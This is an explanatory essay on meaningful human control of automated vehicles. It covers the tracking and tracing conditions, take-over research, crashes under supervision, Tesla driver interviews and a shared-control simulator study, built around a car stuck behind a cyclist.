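# Designing automated vehicles to act on human reasons when no one can intervene

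## What does it mean to control a car that nobody is driving?

An automated vehicle uses software to do some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. The more the software does, the fewer chances people have to correct it, and in many situations no person could react in time. Meaningful human control is a theory of how people can still remain in control of such a vehicle. Philosophers, engineers and psychologists, most of them at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, have been developing it for road traffic since 2017. Roughly, the theory requires that the vehicle behave in line with the reasons of the people its behaviour concerns, and that some person remain answerable for it.

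### The car behind the cyclist

Much of the Delft work returns to one incident. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta, which steers, brakes and accelerates by itself but needs constant driver supervision, comes up behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. The opposite lane is empty, but the law forbids crossing the double solid yellow lines down the middle. The car stays behind the cyclist. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) take the case from an online video and add that human drivers in similar situations may well pass when they can do so safely.

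How the incident ended is less clear, because *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) gives two versions. In one, the Tesla's human driver intervenes after a few seconds and overtakes. In the other, a human driver further ahead overtakes illegally while the Tesla stays put. The first version depends on someone being there to take the wheel, so a driverless taxi in the same situation would stay behind the cyclist.

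The law is a reason to stay behind the cyclist, and so is the risk of a head-on collision, which the lines are there to prevent. The reasons to pass are more numerous and more mixed. The person in the car wants to arrive on time, and drivers stuck behind want to get moving. The cyclist may also prefer to be passed, because it is stressful to have a car close behind for a long time. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put the case to 18 specialists in automated driving, and safety came up as a reason for both choices. Staying behind avoids a risky manoeuvre, but holding up traffic creates other risks. The law also varies by country, and one interviewee noted that in the UK a driver may overtake a cyclist who is riding below 10 miles per hour.

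A reason here is a consideration that counts for or against an action, even if it motivates nobody. The cyclist's safety is a reason not to squeeze past, whether or not the person in the car cares about it.

Early writing on the ethics of automated vehicles dealt mostly with unavoidable crashes, in which the car must hit one person or another. The cyclist case is much more ordinary, which is why the Delft researchers like it. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025), Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues observe that automated vehicles often appear to prioritize strict adherence to traffic rules, whereas human drivers bend the rules to suit the situation. Whether software should bend them too is a separate question, because an engineer who lets it cross a solid line makes that decision for every car that runs the software,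 not just for one driver on one road.

### Who does the driving

Operational control is direct, moment-to-moment control of steering, braking and accelerating. The usual scale for who has it comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (automation on any road). *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) summarises how the levels divide driving between human and vehicle. Levels 2, 3 and 4 are the relevant ones here.

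At level 2 the software steers and sets the speed, but the person in the driver's seat is still the driver and must watch the road the whole time, stepping in whenever necessary. Full Self-Driving Beta is a level 2 system. At level 3 the software does all the driving and the person may attend to something else, but has to take the wheel back when the system signals. Mercedes-Benz won German approval in 2021 for a level 3 system that drives in heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. At level 4 the software also handles its own failures, for instance by bringing the car to a safe stop, so nobody has to stand ready. It does this only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. Waymo's driverless taxis work this way. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) describes a revision that year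 whose chief aims included clarifying the line between levels 3 and 4, which had evidently caused confusion. The revision also added terms for remote support.

These levels assign duties, but only studies of drivers can show whether a person who has watched a car drive itself for an hour can still carry them out. The levels also fit the cyclist case rather badly. At level 2 the driver can pull out and pass. At level 3 nothing would obviously trigger a request for help, since the car is working as its makers intended. At level 4 there may be nobody in the driver's seat.

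SAE's scale divides driving between person and machine, but the Dutch psychologist John Michon had already divided the task itself into three levels in 1985. The strategic level covers planning the trip, such as the route and arrival time. The tactical level covers manoeuvres like overtaking, merging and giving way, and the operational level covers handling the wheel and pedals. Higher levels constrain lower ones. In the cyclist case, getting to the office on time is a strategic goal, whether to follow or pass is a tactical decision, and keeping a certain gap from the bicycle is an operational task.

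In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) derive a notion of control from this scheme, by which a vehicle is under an agent's control to the extent that it responds to that agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations. They find this notion too undemanding. A passenger who has typed in a destination would count as loosely in control of a car without understanding how it works. Software could count as a controller just as a person could, although only a person can bear responsibility for a mistake.

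Michon's three levels also have no obvious place for the law or for the duty not to hurt anyone. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore add a level on top, which some authors call moral and others normative. It covers fairness, avoiding harm and obeying traffic law, which institutions and society shape more than any individual driver does. This level helps explain why the cyclist case is awkward. A moral reason (obey the line) conflicts with a strategic one (arrive on time), while a second moral reason (spare the cyclist) supports both sides. The car has to resolve these conflicts in a single tactical choice.

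### From weapons to cars

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) traces it to the campaign group Article 36 in 2013. A common safeguard in automated warfare was to keep an operator somewhere "in the kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to an attack. Critics thought this far too loose. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that the operator often has an incomplete picture, very little time and a display that may bias the choice, and that people tend to accept what an automated system proposes. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out cases where the operator is involved in the decision but has little influence on it.

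The word "control" remained vague, though. Most definitions in the weapons debate concerned one designated operator, typically a military commander. Santoni de Sio and colleagues point out that the international road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968 are based on a similar idea, that control means one person can directly steer the vehicle.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started instead from the literature on free will. They borrowed John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's idea of "guidance control", which holds that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this idea to a person and a machine. In their theory, a system is under meaningful human control when it meets two conditions, tracking and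 tracing. They also suggested that the theory might apply to automated driving.

### Tracking and tracing

Tracking is the condition that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare it to a thermometer. The mercury rises and falls with the temperature but not with the humidity, so it tracks temperature. Similarly, we can find out what a car tracks by asking which changes in the situation would change its behaviour.

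If somebody repainted the double solid lines beside the Tesla as dashed ones, the car would presumably pass the cyclist. If the lines stay solid and the car stays behind the cyclist whether the opposite lane is empty or full of trucks, its behaviour depends on the paint and not on the danger the paint is meant to prevent. Similarly, if it makes no difference to the car that its passenger is running late or that the cyclist keeps glancing back nervously, the car tracks neither person's reasons.

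Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat signs, traffic lights and traffic norms as carrying the intentions of the people behind them, so a car that follows the painted lines still responds, in a crude way, to the road policymaker. Whether it fails the tracking condition depends on which reasons are relevant, and whose. The Tesla met the condition if only the policymaker's reason counts, but not if the cyclist's unease and the passenger's time count as well, because it ignored both. The definition alone doesn't settle which reasons count, and a good deal of the philosophical work since 2018 has addressed that problem.

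Tracing requires that the system's behaviour lead back to at least one person who designs or uses it. That person must know what the system can and cannot do, and recognise their own moral responsibility for what it does.

If the Tesla had pulled out and struck the cyclist, responsibility could have lain with the engineers who decided how the software treats solid lines, the managers who released it, or the person in the driver's seat. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe how the condition can fail for a car of this type. The manufacturer knows the limits of the system, and perhaps also those of the people who supervise it, but hands responsibility to the driver through the terms and conditions. The driver accepts it while badly overestimating the car or their own ability to retake the wheel, so nobody has both the knowledge and the responsibility.

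A case like this can leave a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004 for machines that learn. Blaming someone is normally fair only if they could to some degree predict and control what happened, and machine learning makes both harder. Some philosophers deny that such gaps exist or that they are new. Santoni de Sio and colleagues take them seriously, and argue that gaps can also arise when nobody can explain what the system did or when nobody fulfills the duty to prevent harm.

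Neither condition guarantees the other. A car might respond well to everyone's reasons even though no one understands how it does so. An engineer might understand a car completely and accept full responsibility for it, yet have built it to tailgate cyclists.

### Why a hand on the wheel does not settle it

On this theory, operational control is not enough for meaningful human control. Human controllers can be technically "in the loop", and legally liable, but unable to steer the system where they want it to go because it makes decisions too fast or handles more information than they can take in. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also apply the tracking condition to the whole traffic system, including drivers, so a person has to respond to the relevant reasons just as a machine does. A driver with both hands on the wheel who brushes past the cyclist at speed has full operational control, but the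 car still fails to track the cyclist's reasons.

Designers, policymakers and society at large can all count as controllers without touching the pedals, if the vehicle reliably responds to their reasons. For example, a legislature that adopted a rule like the British one about slow cyclists would change what every car designed to follow traffic law does behind a slow bicycle, including cars with nobody in them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that people can have more control over vehicles while driving less.

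One might object that this stretches the word "control" too far. Their complaint about Michon's scheme was that it counts people who have only very loose control, and a legislator's control seems looser than a passenger's. The best reply is that the two conditions require more than a general plan. The car's response has to hold up as circumstances change, and somebody has to understand the car and take responsibility for the result. However, that reply is only as good as the available tests for tracking and tracing, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge a standing criticism that the concept is ill-defined and gives designers no concrete guidance.

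The Delft literature is also divided on whether someone must be able to intervene. Suryana's doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), presents the tracing condition for vehicles as requiring at least one person in the control loop who can intervene. Read strictly, this would rule out a driverless taxi unless someone could intervene remotely. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that responsibility can remain without any specific form of operational control, and only this more permissive reading lets the theory apply to a car in which nobody can intervene. Both versions allow for degrees of control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use tracking and tracing as criteria for how far a system is under meaningful human control, and one of the propositions accompanying Suryana's dissertation is that nobody will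 ever hear a system described as "fully" under such control.

### What designers would have to do

Before designers can build a car that tracks human reasons, they have to know which reasons it should track, and whose. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warn that designers who rely on a vague idea of what is "relevant" will make arbitrary and morally problematic choices. The work consists of four tasks, and the cyclist case gives some idea of how hard each one is.

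1. Designers have to identify the people whose reasons count. The Delft simulations of the case include a road policymaker, a driver and the cyclist. They leave out the drivers queueing behind, who also have something at stake.

2. They have to find out what these people's reasons are. The cyclist might want a wide berth, or might mainly want the car to stop following, and the car cannot ask.

3. They have to express the reasons in a form that software can use. "Too close for too long" has to become a distance in metres and a time in seconds, and somebody has to justify the figures.

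4. They have to settle conflicts. If the car stays behind, it respects the policymaker's lines and delays the driver. If it squeezes past with a small gap, the driver gains at the cyclist's expense. A wide pass suits both of them, and it takes the car furthest over the line.

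## How much control does a supervising driver have?

Working out whose reasons a car should follow, and then building a car that follows them, is difficult. Carmakers can instead keep a person in the driver's seat who watches the road and takes over when the car gets something wrong. The Tesla's driver does this in one version of the cyclist story. That case is easy for a supervisor because the car is moving slowly, the problem is in plain view, and nothing terrible happens if the driver takes ten seconds to decide. But supervision also has to work at motorway speed, after an hour in which the car has done nothing wrong.

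### What a take-over requires

Suppose a level 3 car is driving itself along a motorway while the person at the wheel watches a video. Roadworks close the lane ahead, and the car sounds a signal because its makers did not design it to handle roadworks. The driver then has to do four things.

1. Notice the signal and look up from the video.
2. Understand the situation, including where the lane ends, how fast the car is going and what is coming up in the next lane.
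3. Decide whether to brake, change lanes or do both.
4. Act, firmly enough to avoid the roadworks but not so violently as to cause a different accident.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how long drivers take to resume control. It distinguishes the take-over time, which the driver needs, from the time budget, which is the time between the signal to take over and the point where the car can no longer cope. The time drivers take to put their hands back on the wheel varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. The review therefore measures take-over time up to the driver's first conscious input, usually a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal past 10%.

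By this measure, most take-overs look fast. A meta-analysis of 520 cases in the review gives an average of 2.72 seconds, although the averages of individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases involving four manufacturers' cars, and they warn that simulators and real cars can give quite different results. Dense traffic also slowed take-overs in one experiment, where young drivers with nothing else to do needed 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, a bigger difference than a phone conversation made.

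Many experiments give the driver a time budget of 7 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h covers about 230 metres. The average take-over time is under 3 seconds, but some drivers take much longer, and they are the ones a safeguard has to protect. Take-over time also covers only the period until the driver starts to act, so the budget must leave time for the manoeuvre itself. Liang and colleagues compared the budgets that experimenters had recommended with the take-over times they had measured. Drivers took 2.65 seconds on average and the recommended budgets left another 6 seconds, so most of a good budget is for what happens after the driver starts to act. Drivers who get less time tend to react quickly but overreact.

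Longer time budgets help only up to a point. A driver who gets a signal long before anything is visibly wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The review therefore favours budgets that adapt to the driver, set at the predicted take-over time plus a buffer. This is sensible, but the car must predict how slow this driver will be today and detect its own limit that many seconds ahead. If it doesn't detect the problem, the driver gets no signal and therefore has no time budget.

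### Watching without driving

At level 2, there is normally no signal, so the driver has to spot the car's mistakes by watching the road. Everything therefore depends on the first of the four steps, which people are bad at. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) summarises psychological research showing that drivers who only monitor have too little to do. They become less aware of the situation and temporarily less able to perform the task. They become inattentive, react later and sometimes react incoherently. Calvert and colleagues stress that this comes from how human cognition works and is not purely a choice.

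Good situational awareness speeds up the early part of a take-over. In the experiment reported in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with more of it looked back at the road and pressed the mode switch sooner after a request, but awareness added little to explaining when they consciously took control.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the "ironies of automation". One of them, as Suryana puts it, is that human vigilance falls as the system becomes more reliable. Supervising a car that made a mistake every two minutes would be exhausting, but the driver would keep watching. *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* describes another problem, a mismatch between the supervisory skills that automated driving demands and the skills drivers have, which are mostly about handling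 a vehicle. It lists proper training among the requirements for meaningful human control. Training can teach drivers what the car can't do, but it seems less likely to prevent the effects of boredom.

### Three crashes

Calvert and colleagues look at three well-publicised crashes, in each of which somebody was supposed to be supervising.

In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system for steering and speed, drove into the side of a tractor-trailer on a rural highway in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car's sensors did not detect the trailer, so the automatic emergency braking neither warned the driver nor braked. Investigators detected no action by the driver and found that the system was working as designed.

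In Arizona in March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road with a bicycle. The software had detected the pedestrian 6 seconds before the collision, and with 1.3 seconds left it determined that the car needed to brake. The system was operating normally, but Uber had disabled emergency braking and had not designed the system to alert the operator. The operator was distracted and reacted less than a second before impact.

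In May 2018, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, and its driver had minor injuries. Much less is clear about this crash because Calvert and colleagues wrote before the official report and relied on police statements in the press. The car may have followed unclear road markings. The researchers list the driver's state and actions as unknown.

The cars failed the tracking condition because people obviously have reasons to want a car to brake or swerve before it hits someone, and none of these cars did so adequately. The tracing condition has two parts. The first is appreciating that one might be held responsible, which the drivers could presumably do. The second is understanding the system, which Calvert and colleagues take to cover practical ability as well as knowledge, so a driver who has read the manual and still cannot keep watching fails this part. The designers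 know the system's limits but use disclaimers to pass the responsibility on. Calvert and colleagues conclude that nobody in these cases met both parts.

A gap in control is easy to miss if we ask only who has operational control, because there is always an answer. The system has it until the driver takes it, and the system can hand it over whether or not the driver is ready. In the Arizona crash, even an alert 1.3 seconds before impact would have come too late for an average take-over. An operator watching the road could have had more time, but relying on that brings back the problem of staying vigilant.

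We cannot tell from three crashes how often supervision fails, because drivers who step in on time do not make the news. Calvert and colleagues also accept that a person driving manually might not have avoided these accidents either. They nevertheless extend their conclusion to levels 1 to 3 in general. Three cases are weak support for that, and the argument depends mostly on the research on monitoring. The crashes add evidence that the problem is not always a malfunction. In two of them the automation had no fault to repair, and its makers were counting on the driver to handle what it could not do.

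### What Tesla drivers say about supervising

Usually nothing goes wrong while a driver supervises, and the best evidence about this routine supervision comes from interviews. Sina Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta over Zoom, for 78 minutes on average. Two later studies searched 99 of the transcripts for signs of tracking and tracing. The interviewees came largely from Tesla groups on social media, so they were probably keener on the technology than most drivers. They may also have been more careful, because Tesla had picked them for the Beta programme partly on their safety scores.

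In the first study, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues wrote a program to find passages where a word about a driving task, such as "brake", occurred within about 20 words of a word about safety or trust, such as "relax" or "rely". The researchers then read each passage and judged whether the car did what the driver wanted at that moment, for example braking smoothly or changing lanes at a safe distance, and whether the driver felt safe or trusted the car. "Reasons" in this study are therefore drivers' actual wishes about a manoeuvre. The counts below combine accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane.

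| What the driver expressed | Car followed the driver's reasons | Car did not follow them |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 |

The pattern is strong, but it is partly a result of the method. Both judgments come from the same few sentences by the same person, and somebody who complains that the car brakes dangerously late has more or less said that it did not do what they wanted. The 13 passages in the top right are more informative. Seven of them concern braking. One driver felt very safe because they nearly always kept a foot over the accelerator and could override a sudden stop. Another braked by hand when the car was slow to react to a stop sign. These drivers were reassured by their own readiness to step in. In some of the lane-changing cases, the car did something unexpected and the driver felt safe because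 they concluded that it knew better. A survey that only asked drivers whether they felt safe would not distinguish between these reasons.

The second study appeared in a journal in 2025 and forms a chapter of Suryana's dissertation. It covers four safety features: automatic emergency braking, collision warnings, blind spot monitoring, and the steering correction that keeps the car in its lane. The researchers used a similar search but expanded their list of search words with GloVe, a machine learning technique that can find words with related meanings. This time they coded each passage for whether the feature worked as described on Tesla's website, which they used to represent the manufacturer's expectations, and for whether the driver expressed feelings of safety and trust.

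Blind spot monitoring and lane keeping satisfied both the manufacturer and the driver in more than 80% of passages. Drivers liked them on long motorway trips, and one with no peripheral vision on the right found the blind spot display particularly useful. Emergency braking and collision warnings had a much more mixed record. Several drivers credited them with preventing a crash. Others described "phantom braking", where the car brakes for an obstacle that is not there, or said the car had not reacted to debris on the road.

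In other cases, the feature did its job and the driver was still unhappy. The car warned of a vehicle about 200 metres ahead that had plenty of time to turn, or it stayed in its lane but passed much too close to parked cars. No passage described a feature that failed and a driver who felt good about it. So a car can meet its manufacturer's specification without following the driver's reasons, and compliance tests would not reveal this.

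### Did the drivers feel responsible?

The researchers assessed tracing against Tesla's instructions, which require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, stay alert, be ready to correct the car and accept responsibility for it. The answers show a large gap between accepting responsibility and meeting the other three requirements.

The interviewees sounded firm about responsibility itself. Nineteen agreed they had to keep control and responsibility, and one said they would lose in court if they blamed Autopilot. The researchers found no other theme under this heading, but they discarded any theme that fewer than five drivers mentioned, so the results could have left out a few dissenters.

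Drivers' behaviour was looser. Thirty-nine people talked about driving with both hands on the wheel and 13 about driving with one. Some rested a hand on the rim just heavily enough to register on the sensor, or jiggled the wheel when a reminder came up. Drivers said they were constantly ready to intervene when using Full Self-Driving Beta, which they used mostly on city streets and considered unpredictable, but looked at the scenery when using Autopilot on a familiar motorway. A few said that automation made them more attentive, because they no longer had to make small steering corrections and could look further ahead. That is plausible, but an inattentive driver might sincerely believe the same thing.

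Suryana concludes that Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta do not fully meet the requirements for meaningful human control. Tracking fails in glare, bad weather and unpredictable situations. Tracing fails because drivers supervise least where the system seems most dependable, so they may be unprepared for the rare emergency.

The tracking half of this verdict is well supported, at least for safety, the only kind of reason the study examined. The tracing half is harder to assess. The researchers tested only the driver because Tesla assigns responsibility to the driver, but tracing could also lead to an engineer or a manager at the company. They showed only that the driver often does not meet the requirements for tracing. Interviews with customers cannot show whether anyone else meets them, although Tesla's practice of holding the driver responsible gives little reason to think so. The study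 also relies on self-reports, and Suryana notes that no second coder checked the analysis.

### Keeping both parties on the wheel

If drivers stop paying attention because they have nothing to do, one remedy is to keep them involved in steering. In haptic shared control, the driver and the system both apply force to the steering wheel continuously. The driver can feel which way the system is steering and push against it. The usual arrangement is closer to traded control, in which only one of them steers at a time.

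George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared the two in a driving simulator. Their 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, were mostly students and researchers at Delft. Each wore a virtual reality headset and had a steering wheel but no pedals. They drove along a two-way country road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking nine slower vehicles while five others came the other way. They drove manually once, then completed eight automated drives of just under two minutes each, four in each mode. In traded control, the system stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than a small torque (0.2 newton metres) to the wheel, and gradually resumed once the driver had let go for a second.

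In every automated drive, the system had a silent failure: it steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the car would have hit them if the driver had done nothing. The researchers recorded steering forces and the car's path. After each drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, such as whether they had sufficient control, whether the vehicle understood their intentions, and whether they felt responsible for the driving task.

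The researchers had predicted eight differences in behaviour and found four. In standard deviations, and comparing traded with shared control:

| Measure | Traded compared with shared control | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | 1.33 longer | < 0.001 |
| Number of take-overs | 1.37 fewer | < 0.001 |
| Maximum steering force by the driver | 0.57 higher | < 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | 0.35 shorter | 0.03 |

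Researchers found no evidence of a difference in how much the driver and the system steered against each other, how often the driver reversed the steering, how jerky the ride was, or how far the car strayed from its programmed path.

The first two effects are very large but the hardest to interpret, because the researchers had to define a reaction and a take-over differently in the two modes. They counted a take-over in shared control each time the driver and the system started to push against each other, but in traded control only when the driver pushed hard enough to switch the system off. Some of the difference may therefore come from the definitions. Time to collision is calculated the same way in both modes, and on that measure shared control has a real but modest advantage.

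Participants also rated shared control higher for sufficient control, understanding the vehicle, working together, safety, and trust. These comparisons were exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests. Ratings of responsibility were high in both modes and did not differ significantly.

The experiment is a limited test of supervision because participants had no time to get bored. The researchers told them that the system might cause collisions, and it then tried to cause one on every automated drive. The study suggests that drivers who keep steering respond better to a failure they half expect. Whether shared control would keep them alert after several uneventful months is unknown, and the researchers call for longer studies. Shared control also gives up much of what people buy automation for, since drivers cannot rest while they are steering.

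### What driving data can reveal

Interviews depend on memory and goodwill, so a way to measure control from the car's own records would be very useful. George and colleagues tested whether their behavioural measures were associated with the ratings. They predicted 15 links and confirmed one. The more the driver and the system pushed against each other, the less the driver felt the vehicle understood them (a coefficient of −0.34, p = 0.001).

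Behavioural data can show aspects of tracking in this sense. When the driver has a reason to go one way and the system steers another, the sensors record the time and force of the struggle over the wheel. Participants' written comments fit this, as they complained about steering forces that opposed their intentions and manoeuvres that came too early or too late. Many of these complaints concern single moments, so George and colleagues suggest that future studies look at individual events instead of averaging over a whole drive.

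The system in the experiment followed a fixed path and did not adapt to drivers, so it never understood their intentions. Some drivers still felt understood when the path happened to suit them, so the ratings need careful interpretation. An engineer could presumably improve the ratings by making the wheel feel softer, without making the car any more responsive to reasons.

Feelings of control were even more misleading. People who reacted more slowly felt more in control (0.24, p = 0.014), the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which feels more like doing something. A strong feeling of control is no sign that the driver reacted promptly. The researchers also found no link between that feeling and how close the car came to a collision.

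The researchers expected drivers who took over more often, or who moved the car further from its programmed path, to feel more responsible, but they found neither link. With 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a weak link, so this result alone does not prove much. The better argument for Suryana's conclusion that driving data cannot establish tracing is conceptual. Two drivers can turn the wheel at the same moment with the same force and leave identical records, even if one feels fully answerable for the car and the other thinks of it as Tesla's problem. Tracing also concerns people who are nowhere near the car, and steering data do not show what the engineers knew when they released the software or whether any manager accepts responsibility for it. The experiment did not try to measure this part of tracing and asked only about the driver's own sense of responsibility.

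The dissertation is more optimistic about tracking than these results justify. It describes steering forces, reaction times and interventions as closely linked to drivers' perceived control and trust, but only one of the 15 predicted links held up, and another went in the opposite direction from the prediction. Conflict over the steering wheel looks like a promising indicator, while the other measures remain unproven. But this conflict can occur only if somebody is holding the wheel, so the record would show none if the supervisor had stopped paying attention and let go of the wheel.

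### Does a driver have to feel in danger?

In one of the propositions he had to be ready to defend with his dissertation, Suryana maintains that drivers will keep feeling responsible for an automated car only if they constantly see the situation as potentially hazardous.

A fair amount of evidence supports this. The Tesla drivers were watchful with the system they distrusted and relaxed with the one they trusted. In the simulator, people wrote that they felt more responsible in dangerous moments and with an unfamiliar system, and less responsible on a monotonous straight road. George and colleagues cite work in which the "sense of agency", the feeling of causing an action, weakened as automation increased, and people who do not feel that they caused something are less ready to accept moral responsibility for it.

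But the word "only" is too strong, and the proposition seems to conflate accepting responsibility with paying attention. The Tesla drivers who gazed at the scenery accepted that a crash would be their fault, but they still stopped watching the road. The simulator participants also gave high ratings for responsibility in both modes, perhaps because they had been told to intervene when the system behaved unsafely. People seem to accept responsibility fairly easily when told they have it, but their attention fades without a sense of danger. The proposition is more convincing as a claim about attention, which is also the more important claim for road safety.

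On this reading, every improvement that makes the car safer also makes it feel safer, so the driver becomes less likely to catch the remaining errors. Eliminating phantom braking, for example, removes an annoyance and a hazard, but also something that kept drivers alert. The total risk may still fall, since the driver needs to intervene less often. But nobody can count on the driver as an independent second layer of protection, because the driver becomes less reliable as the car improves.

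Carmakers could try to maintain drivers' sense of danger artificially. Exposing drivers to real danger would defeat the purpose of automation, and drivers will find out if the danger is fake. The Tesla owners were already irritated by false collision warnings, and drivers who learn that warnings are usually false have good reason to ignore the next one.

More moderate proposals try to keep drivers attentive without frightening them. Suryana suggests stricter reminders on motorways, where drivers relax, and fewer in towns, where they are already alert, along with checks that are harder to fool than a steering-wheel force sensor. Calvert and colleagues report two more radical positions from other researchers. Some think drivers should always perform part of the driving task, which is the idea behind shared control. Others would skip the levels of automation that require an immediate response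 from the driver and introduce only cars that do not. The second option removes an unreliable supervisor, but also the last person in the car who could correct the automation. A remote operator might take over that role in some situations, but would have to go through the same four steps from further away.

Even a driver who stays alert out of fear is watching for threats to the car. The person in the Tesla behind the cyclist has plenty of time to step in but senses no danger, because the car is slow, the lane is clear and the system is behaving normally. The cyclist feels uneasy, but the driver has no particular reason to notice.

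## Whose reasons should the vehicle follow, and what counts as following them?

A car could respond to the cyclist's unease even if its driver never notices it. Its sensors can measure how closely and for how long it has been following the bicycle, and engineers could program it to drop back after a while. But a car might also drop back because it has reached a lower speed limit, and then it would not be responding to the cyclist's unease. So we need to know what following a reason involves before we can say whose reasons a car should follow.

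### Being right for the wrong reason

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In *Knowledge and Scepticism*, abridged from a 1981 book, Nozick (1988) asks what a true belief needs to be knowledge. In one example he discusses, Henry is driving through the countryside and takes an object in a field for a barn. It is a barn, but the area is full of papier-mâché copies, and Henry would have taken any of them for a barn too. His belief is true, but he doesn't know that he is looking at a barn.

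Nozick therefore adds two conditions. If the thing were false, the person would not believe it, and if it were true, the person would believe it. The second condition excludes another kind of luck. Suppose newspapers report a dictator's death and then falsely deny it. One man misses the denial and still believes the truth, but he would have changed his mind if he had read the later edition. A belief that meets both conditions "tracks" the truth. The conditions concern only situations close to the actual one, so knowledge does not require being right in every imaginable situation.

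We can apply the same test to a car by putting its behaviour in place of the belief and a reason in place of the fact. Suppose a car gives a cyclist a wide berth. It tracks the cyclist's need for space if two things are true:

- without that need, the car would not have moved over;
- with the same need in slightly different circumstances, the car would still have moved over.

A car that follows a fixed rule can do the right thing and still fail a test like this. A car that never crosses a solid line is right to wait behind the cyclist when a truck is coming, but it would also wait if the oncoming lane were empty, so it isn't waiting because of the truck.

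A vehicle can also behave correctly by luck. A car trained on videos in which most cyclists wore reflective jackets might learn to move over for anything reflective. It would give a cyclist in a jacket enough room but squeeze past one without. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a real example, an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was responding to snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

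The fixed rule may still track somebody's reasons over a longer period. A car designed to obey traffic law responds to the legislature over months, through software updates, but doesn't respond to the truck at all. Asking whether a car tracks reasons makes little sense unless we say which reason, and how quickly the car's behaviour should change with it.

Nozick's theory is about belief, and the part about action comes from the idea of guidance control. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) require the person's own "mechanism", the process that leads them to act, to respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate how this can fail with an agoraphobic who sees someone in the street who needs help. The agoraphobic recognises this as a reason to go outside but finds it extremely difficult to do so. We excuse such people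 because the process behind their behaviour does not respond to that reason.

Fischer and Ravizza's fairly lenient standard requires a process to recognise reasons regularly but to act on them only in some circumstances. This works for assigning blame, since someone who knows why they shouldn't speed and speeds anyway is still responsible. It is too lenient for a car, which could meet the standard by detecting nervous cyclists reliably yet giving them room only one time in ten. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set a stricter standard, under which the system has to respond to reasons on a sufficient number of occasions and somebody has to set a reasonable threshold for each use. The system also has to track the relevant facts, because a car that cannot detect a cyclist cannot respond to the cyclist's reasons.

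A car could track human reasons perfectly and still behave badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack. The weapon does what the commander wants, so it meets the tracking condition, and the commander is culpable. Similarly, a car that tailgated bicycles whenever its owner was in a hurry would closely track its owner's reasons.

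### From the brake pedal to society's values

A single manoeuvre usually has many reasons. In an example from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, a car steers right because the driver wants to leave the motorway. She also wants to get home, to go to bed early, and to do well at work. The philosopher Donald Davidson called this the "accordion effect", because we can stretch or squeeze the explanation and it remains correct.

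Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange these reasons on a "proximity scale". Proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake, are close to the behaviour and usually too simple to break down further. Distal reasons are more complex and further away in time, and they affect the behaviour only through more proximal ones. The scale has no units and only puts reasons in order. Someone on Earth who steers a rover on Mars may have to wait about 14 minutes for it to turn, but the intention to steer is still the most proximal reason.

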